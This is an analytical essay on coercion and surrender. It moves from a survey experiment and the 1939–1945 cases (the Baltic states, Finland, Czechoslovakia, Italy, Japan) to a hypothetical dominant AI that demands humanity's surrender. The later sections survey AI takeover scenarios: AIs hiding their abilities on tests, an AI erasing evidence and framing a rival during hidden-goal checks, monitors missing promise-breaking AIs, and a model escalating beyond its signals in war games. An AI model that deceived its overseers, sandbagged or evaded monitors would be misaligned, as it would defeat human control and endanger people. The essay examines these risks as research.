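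The researchers varied two main details at random. Some respondents read that the United States had military superiority in the region, and others that China did. Some read that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over another group of islands, and others that it had pressed Vietnam to renegotiate. Respondents then chose how firmly to resist, on a four-point scale. They also rated, from 0 to 4, how likely China was to contest the American military presence if the United States refused, and how likely it was to do so later even if the United States agreed.

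| Effect on | Chinese superiority | Record of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the threat | +0.397 | −0.005 |
| Credibility of the assurance | −0.181 | +0.340 |
| Resolve to resist | −0.184 | −0.287 |

Chinese superiority made the threat more believable and the promise less so, as the theory predicts. A record of restraint made the promise more believable, had no detectable effect on how believable the threat was, and made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist. This suggests that a coercer can strengthen its promise without weakening its threat.

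On balance, though, Chinese superiority made respondents more willing to give in. It reduced their trust in the promise not to punish them, which made them more inclined to resist, but it also increased their fear, which had a larger effect. This limits the claim that strong states' threats fail because those states are strong.

The effects are also small. Chinese superiority lowered the credibility of the promise by less than a fifth of one step on the scale. This was the least secure of the main results. Under the strictest correction for multiple comparisons, it falls short of statistical significance in the simplest analysis but reaches it when the analysis controls for respondents' age, education and other characteristics.

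The effect of restraint may be partly due to the experiment's wording, which is in Cebul and colleagues' appendix. Respondents who read that China had pressed Vietnam to renegotiate also read that Vietnam doubted China would ever be satisfied with a compromise. That comes close to telling them not to trust the promise. The experiment shows that people act on distrust when they have a clear reason for it, but real governments often have to interpret a more confusing record.

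The public may also think differently from leaders, so the researchers looked separately at 296 respondents who were over 40 and had a college degree. In this group, a record of restraint reduced resolve about 50% more than in the whole sample, and Chinese superiority had no clear effect on resolve. This may be because people with more experience think further ahead and worry more about what a strong China would do next. But the group is small, so an effect of the same size would be harder to detect.

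Every respondent read the same threat, so the experiment can't show whether being threatened made people more defiant, an effect that *Coercion and Provocation* studies with survey experiments. The demand was also the same for everyone, which may explain why power helped the coercer here, while stronger coercers fail more often in Sechser's dataset. Real coercers choose their demands, and both Sechser's bargaining model and Haun's theory suggest that strong ones ask for more. The contrast suggests that the main reason for the gap in success rates is large or risky demands rather than weak assurances, though one survey about an imaginary dispute can't settle the question.

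Weak assurances may matter more when nobody doubts the threat. Cebul and colleagues point out that a coercer whose threat is already convincing has less to gain from more power and may still lose trust. In the earlier rule, *q* can keep rising after *p* has neared its maximum of 1. The researchers' experiment didn't include such a coercer. The typical respondent thought China was as likely as not to carry out its threat, so extra power could still make the threat much more believable.

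## Does the rule hold when the demand is total surrender?

Most studies of coercion concern limited demands, such as a disputed island or a set of missiles. A coercer that demands total surrender wants the target's army and government as well. That changes the calculation in the earlier compliance rule, under which the target gives in when (*p* − *q*)*H* is greater than *v*.

If punishment would do 100 units of harm and defiance has a 0.9 chance of being punished, a target that would lose 20 by complying could accept up to a 0.7 chance of being punished anyway. If it would lose 80 by complying, that limit falls to 0.1, and the target needs a promise that is almost certain to be kept.

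A broken promise also does more damage after total surrender, because a government that has disarmed can't fight if the coercer comes back for more, while one that has given up only an island still has its army. If betrayal would do 200 units of harm instead of 100, the limit falls to 0.05. Reputation, the motive for resisting in Sechser's model, matters less here because a target that gives up everything has little left to defend in a later dispute.

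By these calculations, states should almost never surrender completely, yet some do. The rule doesn't account for an attacker's ability to take what it demanded if it wins. Suppose that punishment for defiance means a successful invasion, which costs the target the same 80 on top of the 100. With a 0.9 chance of invasion, defiance costs 162 on average, and the target complies as long as the chance of betrayal is below 0.41. The target's choice therefore depends heavily on how much it thinks it could save by fighting.

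### Four neighbours of the Soviet Union

In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union signed a pact that secretly divided much of Eastern Europe between them. The pact assigned Estonia, Latvia and Finland to the Soviet side, and Lithuania was added a few weeks later. The Soviet Union then made demands on all four.

| Country | Soviet demand in 1939 | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Military bases | Signed a treaty on 28 September | Soviet occupation in June 1940, annexation in August |
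| Latvia | Military bases | Signed a treaty on 5 October | The same |
| Lithuania | Bases for 20,000 troops, in return for part of the Vilnius region | Signed a treaty on 10 October | The same |
| Finland | Border land, islands and a naval base at Hanko | Refused the main demands | Soviet invasion on 30 November, peace with loss of territory on 12 March 1940 |

In the Baltic treaties, the Soviet Union promised to respect each country's sovereignty. Just before midnight on 14 June 1940, Moscow gave Lithuania an ultimatum demanding a new government and entry for an unspecified number of troops. Latvia and Estonia received similar ultimatums two days later. All three already had Soviet garrisons inside their borders, and they gave in. Rigged elections produced communist governments that asked to join the Soviet Union, which had annexed all three countries by 6 August. The following June, Soviet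 police deported tens of thousands of people from the three countries.

This is the second demand that Schelling warned about. The bases looked like a limited concession, but they left the Baltic armies able to do little about the next demand. The broken treaties don't contradict the idea that a threat needs an assurance, because that idea is about what the target expects when it gives in. The Baltic governments may have given in without fully believing the promise, because they thought a war would be worse.

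Finland was willing to give up something too. Besides the islands in Fearon's account, Moscow wanted land on the Karelian Isthmus, where Finland had its main defences, and a lease on Hanko, a port about 100 kilometres from Helsinki. In return it offered a stretch of forest further north. The Finns proposed smaller changes to the border, and their general staff was reportedly ready to give up the Petsamo area in the far north. It would not give up Hanko, which it thought would be a pistol in Finland's back in Soviet hands. The Finns refused the concessions that would have most weakened their ability to resist further demands.

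Finland lost about 26,000 dead or missing in 105 days of war, and the Soviet Union lost at least 126,000. Under the peace treaty Finland gave up the whole isthmus and other territory, and leased Hanko to the Soviet Union after all. More than 400,000 Finns had to leave their homes. Finland fought the Soviet Union again from 1941 to 1944, this time alongside Germany. It lost another 63,000 dead or missing and had to give up Petsamo. But Finland kept its own government, while the Baltic states did not recover their independence until 1991.

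Finland and the Baltic states differed in more than their response to Stalin's demands, so their fates don't show that defiance was the better choice. Finland put at least 300,000 soldiers into the field, and its forests, lakes and winter favoured the defenders. The Baltic states were smaller and flatter. If they had fought in 1939, they might have lost their independence a few months earlier and suffered a war as well. No one can know what Stalin would have done if Finland had signed. He set up a communist government for Finland as soon as the war began, which suggests that he wanted the whole country by then, but Finland's refusal may have enlarged his aims.

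The months after the Winter War are more informative. By the spring of 1940 Finland, like the Baltic states, had a treaty with Moscow and a Soviet base on its soil. Unlike them, it had an army that had just shown it could inflict heavy losses on an invader. That army probably protected Finland more than the treaty did, although Germany's growing interest in the country also helped.

### Hácha in Berlin

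Czechoslovakia had lost its border fortifications along with the Sudetenland in 1938. On the night of 14 March 1939, its president, Emil Hácha, went to Berlin to see Hitler. Hitler told him the German army would invade within hours, and Hermann Göring, who commanded the air force, threatened to bomb Prague. Hácha signed a paper placing his country under German protection, and German troops occupied it on 15 March.

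Hácha had little reason to trust Hitler, who had said less than six months earlier that he had no more territorial demands in Europe. If a threat works only when the target expects compliance to end the punishment, we would expect Hácha to have refused.

But Germany was threatening two different harms. It was going to occupy the country whatever Hácha did, and would bomb only if he resisted. He expected to lose the country either way (*p* was close to 1 in the sums above), so only the bombing was left to bargain over. He could sign without trusting Hitler, as long as he believed Germany would not bomb a city it was about to acquire undamaged. Pauly's remark that targets do not commit suicide for fear of death therefore needs an exception for a target that expects to die anyway.

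Hácha's submission spared Prague the threatened bombing but little else. He stayed on as nominal president of a German protectorate. In 1942 the Germans executed Alois Eliáš, who had been his prime minister until the previous September and had kept in contact with the Czechoslovak government in exile.

### Why a total victor still bargains

Hácha had almost nothing to bargain with, which is unusual even for a losing side. *Strategic Surrender* (Kecskemeti 1958), by a social scientist at the American research organisation RAND, examined how France, Italy, Germany and Japan gave up in the Second World War. The book defines surrender as an agreement to "dispense with a last round of fighting" (quoted in a review by Amrine 1958). Such an agreement spares the loser pointless deaths and saves the winner lives and time. A beaten army that could still make the last round long or bloody therefore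 has something to bargain with. In 1940, for instance, France kept part of its sovereignty, and Germany avoided a long final campaign.

Kecskemeti thought Germany's surrender in 1945 was the only truly unconditional one of the four. Even then, the Germans gained from how they surrendered. After Hitler's death, Admiral Dönitz's caretaker government kept fighting the Soviets while its troops surrendered readily to the British and Americans. Meanwhile, between two and a half and three million soldiers and civilians escaped the Soviet advance. Germany had lost on both fronts and faced the same formal demand from all its enemies, but its forces resisted the enemy whose treatment they feared more. This is good evidence that assurance matters even in total defeat, and that it can be unspoken.

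Italy's surrender shows how loosely the Allies used the word "unconditional". The armistice of September 1943, reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *Surrender of Italy, Germany and Japan, World War II* (1946), gave the Allies Italy's fleet and airfields. It also bound Italy to obey political and economic conditions that the Allies would send later. General Eisenhower announced that Italy's forces had surrendered unconditionally. But the Allies wanted Italian help against Germany, so they dealt with the king and his prime minister, Marshal Badoglio, and later treated Italy almost as an ally.

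Kecskemeti criticised the whole policy of demanding total surrender. If the victor refuses to deal with the enemy's rulers and waits for them to fall, there may be nobody left with the authority to surrender.

### Japan's one condition

The Allies' demand on Japan came with assurances too. On 26 July 1945 the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration, which called for the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces and threatened "prompt and utter destruction" otherwise. The Allies would occupy parts of Japan, take away its empire and punish war criminals. They also promised that disarmed soldiers could go home, that Japan could keep its peaceful industries, and that the occupiers would leave once the Japanese had freely established a peaceful government. The declaration did not mention the Emperor.

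Kecskemeti thought Japan got such concessions because of the strength it still had. *Japanese Termination of the Pacific War*, by the historian Junichiro Shoji, gives some support for this. At a White House meeting in June, Admiral William Leahy, who wanted to soften the terms, expected an invasion to be about as deadly as the battle for Okinawa, which killed or wounded some 35 percent of the American force. In July the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, advised President Truman to offer conditions because he thought a landing would probably set off last-ditch resistance.

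Hasegawa (2005) argues in *Racing the Enemy* that Truman issued the Potsdam Declaration to justify using the atomic bomb. If so, it resembled the ultimatums that Haun thinks great powers sometimes issue hoping they will be refused.

An atomic bomb devastated Hiroshima on 6 August. On 9 August the Soviet Union attacked Japanese-held Manchuria, and a second bomb hit Nagasaki while the six men who directed the war were meeting in Tokyo. The foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, wanted to accept the Potsdam terms on the single condition that the imperial house survive. The army minister, Korechika Anami, and the two chiefs of staff wanted three more conditions: that Japan not be occupied, that it disarm its own forces, and that it try its own war criminals.

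Anami told the cabinet that keeping the armed forces intact was the best way to guarantee the Emperor's position. He said that a surrender with one condition and no army to back it would amount to an unconditional one. This is the commitment problem, and his reasoning is hard to fault. But Togo's side thought the Allies would treat four conditions as a refusal, and that night Emperor Hirohito sided with Togo.

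The offer Japan sent on 10 August set a broader condition than before. Japan would accept the Potsdam terms if they did not prejudice the Emperor's "prerogatives" as a sovereign ruler. Frank, in *Ending the Asia-Pacific War*, argues that this would have placed Hirohito above the Allied commander and let him block reforms.

The American secretary of state, James Byrnes, answered for the Allies on 11 August. He said that the Emperor's authority would be subject to the Allied commander, and that the Japanese people would freely decide their ultimate form of government. Byrnes neither promised to keep the Emperor nor threatened to remove him. But he required the Emperor to order Japan's forces to lay down their arms, so he evidently expected him to remain in place at least for the surrender.

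Anami and others wanted to reject the reply, and the prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, wavered. On 13 August a telegram arrived from the Japanese minister in Sweden which, according to Shoji, described news reports that the United States had overcome Soviet and other opposition to keeping the imperial system. Schelling and Jervis would have recognised the effect, since Japan's leaders had overheard their enemy arguing with an ally on Japan's behalf. Suzuki told the cabinet that he found no evil intent in the reply, and Hirohito told his advisers that he believed the other side meant well. They also had Italy's surrender as a precedent. American Heritage recounts that the Japanese government had followed it closely and seen that the king and Badoglio stayed in place.

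Hirohito overruled the objectors on 14 August, and a coup attempt by middle-ranking officers failed that night. Truman announced that Japan's acceptance contained no qualification. *Conditional Surrender* (Shuster and Shimodaira, 2020) nevertheless describes the surrender as conditional. Truman was formally right, because Japan had dropped its condition, but Japan's leaders surrendered believing that the Allies would probably honor it anyway.

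### Bombs, the Soviet attack or the reply?

Historians disagree about why Japan surrendered. Hasegawa thinks the Soviet attack mattered more than the atomic bombs. Until 9 August Japan's leaders had hoped that Stalin would help them negotiate a peace, and the attack ended that hope. Hirohito then accepted the Allied terms because he feared what would happen to the throne if the Soviets had a say in the occupation. Later that month a Soviet general did propose that an Allied body might eventually control the Japanese government, and the Americans refused. If Hasegawa is right, Byrnes's reply only had to look safer than whatever Moscow might offer later.

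Frank relies on what people said at the time. Hirohito spoke repeatedly of the conventional and atomic bombing, his lost faith in the army's plan to defend the home islands, and the "domestic situation", a euphemism for the danger of revolt. He explicitly mentioned the Soviet attack only twice. Frank thinks the attack mattered more to Japanese commanders overseas, who knew little about atomic weapons but could see the threat from Soviet armies.

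Counting mentions is unreliable when speakers choose their reasons to suit an audience. Frank himself quotes the navy minister, Mitsumasa Yonai, who called the bombs and the Soviet attack "gifts from the gods" because they spared the government from admitting its troubles at home. On the other hand, Hasegawa concedes that nobody knows what was said on the afternoon of 9 August, when Hirohito's closest adviser apparently persuaded him to drop the three extra conditions. The two bombs and the Soviet invasion came within four days, so historians may never be able to separate their effects.

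Some historians argue that Japan would have surrendered almost at once if the United States had promised earlier to let it keep the Emperor. *Unconditional Surrender and the American Case Against the Modification of a Controversial Policy* and Frank both dispute this. In mid-July the Japanese ambassador in Moscow advised Togo that the best terms available were unconditional surrender with the imperial house preserved. Togo rejected even that, and American codebreakers read the exchange. His refusal is strong evidence that the promise would not have been enough in July, but it doesn't show that Japan would have surrendered in August without any hope that the throne would survive.

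The shocks of August and the Allied reply probably affected Japan's decision in different ways. Japan's army had been counting on a bloody invasion to win better terms, but Suzuki later told American interrogators that, with atomic bombs, the United States might not have needed to invade at all. Fighting on no longer seemed likely to save anything, so in terms of the rule, the shocks made defiance worse. The reply kept compliance bearable. If Byrnes had announced that the Allies would put Hirohito on trial, Anami would have had a much stronger case, though he might still have lost.

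Japan's bargaining position may have been better than Hirohito thought. American planners had expected six Japanese divisions on Kyushu, where they meant to land first. By August intercepted messages had revealed fourteen, and the American navy's leaders were turning against the invasion. But Frank also points out that the Americans could have cut Japan's railways within days and exposed about half its people to starvation. The troops defending the beaches could have done little to prevent this.

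### A promise the loser cannot enforce

After Japan surrendered, Anami's objection became a practical matter. The U.S. State Department's *Instructions to General of the Army Douglas MacArthur (Message No. 1)* (1945), dated 6 September, told the Allied commander that relations with Japan did not rest on a contract. The United States would still carry out the intentions it had stated at Potsdam, as a policy announced in good faith. MacArthur was not to discuss the limits of his authority with the Japanese.

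The United States largely kept its word. Hirohito remained on the throne, though without political power, and the occupation ended in 1952. Good faith may have played a part, but Washington also needed Hirohito. Senior commanders in China and Southeast Asia at first said they would not obey the surrender order, and for several days nobody could be sure that the armed forces would comply. The September instructions also told MacArthur to govern through the Japanese authorities wherever that worked. By contrast, the existing governments in the Baltic states were only an obstacle to Stalin.

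Hácha's submission contradicts the strict claim that targets yield only when they expect compliance to end the punishment, unless "the punishment" means the bombing alone. A looser claim, that compliance has to look less bad than defiance, fits every case here, but it is much harder to refute because any surrender can count as proof that defiance looked worse. The Germans who fled west and the Japanese who studied Byrnes's wording are better evidence for Schelling and Pauly, because their behaviour depended on how they expected the victors to treat them.

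Kecskemeti's bargaining argument also has a limit, which he himself identified when he considered a power that could destroy an enemy's forces in a single first strike. The weaker side might then surrender without fighting. As Amrine observes, it would have almost nothing left to bargain with.

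## Why would people doubt a dominant AI that demanded surrender?

A dominant AI, meaning a system or group of systems able to defeat organised human resistance, would come close to the power that Kecskemeti imagined. The case is hypothetical, and very little has been written directly about an AI that demands surrender. Researchers have mostly studied wars between AI and people, takeovers in which the AI makes no demand, and deals that people might offer to an AI. Any parallel between a dominant AI and a strong state is an untested inference.

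### What would it need surrender for?

An AI that could take everything it wanted by force would not need anyone's compliance. Announcing a demand would only give people time to cut the power to its computers or destroy something it valued. A demand makes sense if fighting would be costly, or if people have to supply part of what the AI wants, perhaps by running its power stations, building its chips or obeying its orders. Their role would be like that of the man in Schelling's come-along hold, who walks to jail himself.

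A demand for surrender would suggest that the AI expected to gain something from compliance. It wouldn't show how long the AI would need people, or whether it was bluffing. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on disarmament and war, points out that even a country almost certain to win would rather settle than fight.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models what people would have left to bargain with. In this model, an AI wants something if it reliably acts to get it, whatever goes on inside it. An AI that doesn't care about people may still depend on what they supply, and they may be able to damage it if talks fail. Roughly, the AI will leave people as well off as they were before AI only if these two kinds of leverage together are worth more to it than the share of resources people need.

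Suppose, for illustration, that people need 20 percent of all resources to live as well as before, and that the AI would produce 30 percent less without their work. A deal is possible. If robots take over enough of the work to cut that loss to 10 percent, the deal fails unless people could also destroy another 15 percent of what the AI can produce. If the AI's output then grows tenfold and people can do no more damage than before, that damage falls from 15 percent of output to 1.5 percent, and the deal fails again.

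The economics writer Noah Smith has argued that people could keep well-paid work even if AI did every task better, because the amount of AI is limited. Smith allows an exception if energy can be turned into more computing, because starving people to make more AI could then be profitable. Mohseni replies that Smith's argument shows only that people would add something to production. They might still add less than they need to live on.

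Mohseni's standard is whether people end up better off than they were before AI. People facing an ultimatum would apply a lower standard, because they would be comparing surrender with war. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if talks failed, so everyone could accept a peaceful agreement that still left people worse off than if they had never met the AI.

Some people may have more leverage than others. In Mohseni's model, if the AI can get the same help from any of several groups, the groups undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have without an agreement. An AI that began with an ultimatum to humanity might end up making separate offers to whoever controls the chip factories.

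### Goldstein on war between AI and people

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies Fearon's explanation of war to conflicts of this kind. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can plan around people's decisions, and have roughly human-level power. They might be one system, a swarm of copies or something like a government.

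As in Fearon's account, a war destroys part of what the two sides could have divided. If each side has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy 20 percent, each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 40 percent. Goldstein offers three explanations for war that seem especially likely to apply between AI and people.

People and the AI may disagree about who would win. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. If the AI put its chances at 80 percent and people thought the odds were even, the AI would demand at least 64 percent of the total and people would demand at least 40, which add up to more than 100. Goldstein expects such disagreements because nobody knows how to estimate the chance of victory from an AI's test scores, and there has never been a war with AI to learn from. People may also be overconfident if they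 have only ever thought of AI as a servant, and both sides have reasons to bluff.

Even if people and an AI agree on today's odds of winning a conflict, those odds will change. AI systems improve, sometimes abruptly, as developers use more data and computing power, and the systems may learn to improve themselves. People would then be in the position of Fearon's declining state, which has a reason to attack before it weakens further, and an AI that foresaw an attack would have a reason to strike first. Some compromises would also shift power. In Goldstein's example, an AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker. Surrender would instead weaken people, who would give up their ability to switch the AI off, much as Czechoslovakia gave up its fortifications.

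The third explanation concerns how far a war would spread. Enemies often limit a war by stopping at a line both can recognise, such as a river or the use of poison gas, even if they never discuss it. Schelling called these lines focal points. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

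Human armies get some of that confidence because each side has civilians and cities that the other could attack. An AI may have neither, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein notes that no Geneva Convention would govern the first war between AI and people. People who surrender usually depend on such conventions for their safety, so without one they would have less reason to trust a promise to spare them.

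Goldstein suggests making war less likely by measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. Letting AI systems take part in democratic politics might also help. Most of these measures would have to come before a crisis, and limiting growth would come too late once an AI was dominant.

### Would a far stronger AI negotiate?

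A far stronger AI might see no need to negotiate, and Goldstein largely accepts this. He leaves such systems out of his argument, comparing them to people who step on anthills, because the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power approaches its limit. He replies that there is a wide range of AI abilities between too weak to be dangerous and too strong to bargain with. This is a reasonable defence of the paper, but it doesn't extend the argument to a dominant AI. The sudden jumps in ability that Goldstein expects could also take AI through that range quickly.

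In the same model, the range of deals that both sides prefer to war is exactly as wide as the share of resources that war would destroy. If an AI had a 99 percent chance of winning and a war would destroy 1 percent of resources, the AI could expect about 98 percent by fighting, so people could get at most about 2 percent in a deal. Both sides would still prefer such a deal to war, but the AI might not think it worth the trouble of negotiating.

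A demand for surrender is more plausible from an AI that expects to win but would suffer real damage in a fight or still needs people's work. Disagreement about who would win should then matter less than it does in Goldstein's case, as long as the AI can show its strength without revealing how to counter it. The commitment problem would remain, because the AI would probably keep growing stronger after people surrendered.

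### A believable threat and a weak promise

If power makes a state's promises less credible, as Cebul and colleagues argue, a dominant AI's promises should be even less credible. Hardly anyone would doubt its threat, so more power would mainly raise *q*, the chance of punishment after compliance. A strong state may be able to offset this if it has a record of restraint or if other states would punish it for breaking its word, but probably neither would be true of a dominant AI.

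Good behaviour before the crisis would be weak evidence, because the AI would not yet have had the power to do otherwise. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which compared what AI models signalled with what they did in simulated nuclear crises, gives a small example of behaviour changing with the stakes. Over 21 games, Anthropic's model Claude matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation. It went further than it had signalled 70 percent of the time at middle levels and 60 percent at high levels. This was a game, and it measured escalation rather than the treatment of opponents who had given in, but Claude's conduct at low stakes was a poor guide to what it did later.

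A commitment has to make backing out impossible or attach a penalty to it, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes, and after a total surrender people would have no obvious way to impose that penalty. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which is about states racing to build AI far more capable than people, argues that no realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. Mohseni adds that once people have lost their leverage, only another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself could enforce any law protecting them. People would have to ask the same questions about that other AI.

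People might also be unable to tell what the AI's aims are. Developers train these systems rather than writing in their goals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which asks how a United States with overwhelmingly powerful AI could reassure other countries, notes that current training sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour. So a published rule against harming people who surrender would not be enough, even if the developers meant it. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* remarks that a deal in which an AI agrees not to kill us seems impossible to verify.

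In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that a rogue AI would be rational. He writes that when today's models defy people, they have usually lapsed into a deluded or malicious persona. If he is right, people would have reason to doubt an AI's promise even if keeping it would serve the AI's goals, because the AI might not pursue those goals consistently.

People might also discover that the AI had hidden its abilities. In Mohseni's model, highly capable AIs have a reason to do badly on tests if people would halt any such AI they recognised, provided that hiding is easy and likely to work. This applies to well-meaning AIs as well as hostile ones, so hiding would not prove bad intentions, but it would make the AI's word harder to trust.

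### Who is bound by the promise?

A promise from one AI may not bind its copies, its successors or its rivals. Mohseni models a population of AIs in which those that keep more resources spread faster. Aligned AIs leave some resources to people because they care about people, and misaligned ones keep everything. AIs that left people a share because of a promise should also spread more slowly than those that kept everything.

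Suppose the promise-keepers leave people 10 percent, while monitors catch half of the promise-breakers and confiscate 30 percent of what those caught have. The breakers then lose 15 percent on average, more than the keepers give up, so they die out. If the monitors catch only 30 percent of the breakers, the average loss falls to 9 percent and the breakers spread.

The problem gets worse if the monitors come from the same population of AIs, because some of them will be promise-breakers too. With the original numbers, the promise-keepers lose control once a third of the population has defected. A sincere AI might therefore make an offer that its successors would not honour. Pauly's spoilers pose a similar problem for states, but a human government's allies can't copy themselves as AIs can.

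### After people surrender

Surrender could also end the AI's need for people. If it takes five years to build robots that can run the power stations, the AI has a practical reason to treat the staff well until then. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that an AI might spare people to keep human allies, but only for a transitional period. It might also kill people to hold on to power if they still threatened it. Disarmament would weaken that motive, so the effect of surrender depends partly on whether the AI had needed people or seen them as a threat.

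Even people who doubted the promise might give in, as Hácha did. If being killed counts as a harm of 100 and surrendering itself as a loss of 30, people who thought defiance carried a 99 percent chance of death would do better to surrender as long as the chance of being killed anyway was below 69 percent. If they thought they had a one-in-three chance of stopping the AI and surviving, that limit would fall to about 37 percent. Doubts about the promise would therefore matter most while resistance still looked possible, which is also when the AI would have most to gain from a surrender.

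### Takeover scenarios with and without terms

In writing about AI takeover, the AI rarely offers terms. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, Clymer (2025) imagines an AI called U3 that seems cooperative while it secretly gains control of its developer's systems. The takeover depends on this concealment, and the survivors end up confined.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised the American president after rogue AI agents launched a worldwide cyberattack. The main lessons were about identifying the attacker, protecting infrastructure and planning a response, and none were about answering a demand. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. People who received an ultimatum might first have to agree on who had sent it.

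Estimates of how many people would die don't cover a negotiated surrender. Redwood Research guesses that about half of all living people would die if AIs took over, but its definition of takeover excludes power that AIs gain through deals they largely honour. Levin puts the figure at around 89 percent. He expects people to fight back and either defeat the AI early or be overwhelmed, leaving the AI with every reason to kill the survivors.

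*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, written with the AI Futures Project team, is a variant of *AI 2027*, an earlier forecast in story form. It follows Agent-4, an AI whose goals conflict with those of its American developer. Agent-4 escapes before the government can shut it down and allies itself with China's leading AI, Deep-2. It then weighs killing or disempowering everyone against striking a deal. Agent-4 isn't dominant at this point, because the Americans have another capable AI, Elara-3, that looks increasingly trustworthy.

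According to a reader's comment on the scenario, the resulting treaty lets Agent-4 use up to 25 percent of the resources of space and Deep-2 up to 50 percent. The rest goes to people through ordinary mechanisms, such as companies that pay for the right to mine asteroids. Consensus-1, a superintelligence that rules the Earth, enforces these shares with robotic police.

These terms assume that people can trust the enforcer, but the story gives reasons to doubt that. Earlier, the American government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other for hidden goals. Agent-4 removes the evidence against itself and casts suspicion on Elara-3, and the human experts can't tell for certain which AI to believe. Agent-4 and an earlier version of Deep-2 secure their own bargain in a way people could not, by merging into one interdependent system so that neither can betray the other.

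In other writing about deals with AIs, people usually make the offer. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers paying misaligned AIs that are too weak to have a good chance of taking over, in return for help against stronger ones later. It warns that a powerful AI might ignore any offer and try to take over. People would also have to offer an AI more because it can't be sure they will pay.

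The same reasoning should apply to an AI that wants people to surrender. If people thought there was an even chance that the AI would give them nothing, they would value its terms at about half of what it promised, so it would have to promise twice as much. But that would also double what it could gain by breaking its word.

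## Could an AI prove that it would keep its promise?

Better terms won't persuade people who expect the AI to break its promise. The AI would do better to make itself unable to break the promise, and it may be able to do this more convincingly than a state can. Nobody can look inside a president's head to check whether a promise is sincere, and the next president may ignore it. But an AI is a computer program, so people could in principle read it, run it through thousands of simulated surrenders to see how it treats those who surrender, and check that every copy is the same. Mohseni thinks a constraint inside the AI could still protect people who had lost their leverage, and a promise built into its program would be such a constraint.

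### Promises written as programs

Game theorists have studied promises of this kind for about twenty years, mostly with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 point each instead of 3.

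In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz changed the game so that each player hands in a program, which reads the other player's program before choosing. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes his example, CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. If both players hand in CliqueBot, each gets 3. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch, and the pair is called a program equilibrium.

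CliqueBot will defect against a program that differs from it by a single comma. A more flexible program, DupocBot, looks for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, showed that two DupocBots cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Roughly, if you can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then you can prove the statement. A proof that both programs cooperate would make both cooperate, so by the theorem such a proof exists.

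A demand for surrender is simpler in one respect, because only the AI has to be readable. In the game from Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, the target complies only if the coercer binds itself both to punish defiance and to spare those who comply. A single program could do both. People who read it would surrender and get 4 points, instead of the 1 they would get by defying. The AI would also get 4. It could get 5 by betraying people who surrendered, but it would get only 2 if they didn't believe its threat or its promise, so it gains by binding itself. It also escapes Pauly's assurance dilemma, since the program makes the punishment depend on what people do.

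An AI that can bind itself can also make harsher threats. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in June 2026, DiGiovanni imagines two AIs, Alice and Bob, that can commit themselves to programs before they bargain. Alice might choose a program that demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise the program accepts no less than half, and fights if the two can't agree. A program like Alice's would demand everything from people once it could predict that they would yield.

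Agents in this model can also refuse to learn what the other side has committed to, so that the other side gains nothing by committing early. DiGiovanni calls this risky, because both sides may do it. The model assumes that both bargainers are AIs and that every commitment is fully credible, but credibility is in doubt when people face an AI.

### Checking the program

To rely on the promise, people would have to know what the program does, that the AI is really running it, and that nothing will replace it.

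The programs in these games are short and meant to be read. A modern AI is a neural network made of billions of numbers adjusted in training, and it has no line of code that states a rule about people who surrender. People could ask other AIs to help them interpret it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models understand much simpler programs. They asked the models whether each of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right about 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent after the researchers scrambled the names in the code. Newer models would probably do better, but this was an easy version of the task.

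A formal proof would be better evidence than another AI's opinion. Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so readers don't have to trust whoever found the proof. An AI could offer people a proof of this kind about itself. But a proof that it would spare people needs a definition of sparing them that rules out everything from a nuclear strike to a slow cut in the food supply. Cooperation is easier to define in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it is one of two moves.

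The AI might also show people one program and run another. CliqueBot is safe because the rules of the game guarantee that the code it reads is the code that runs. The results of Critch and colleagues also require full visibility into the other side's true operating procedures. A dominant AI could run a different program in a data centre that nobody knew about.

Duclaux and colleagues point out that full transparency is a strong assumption, so they also studied programs that have only partial information about each other. With no information, the game reverts to the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma and both sides defect. In their experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation, so even an incomplete inspection of the AI could make its promise somewhat more believable.

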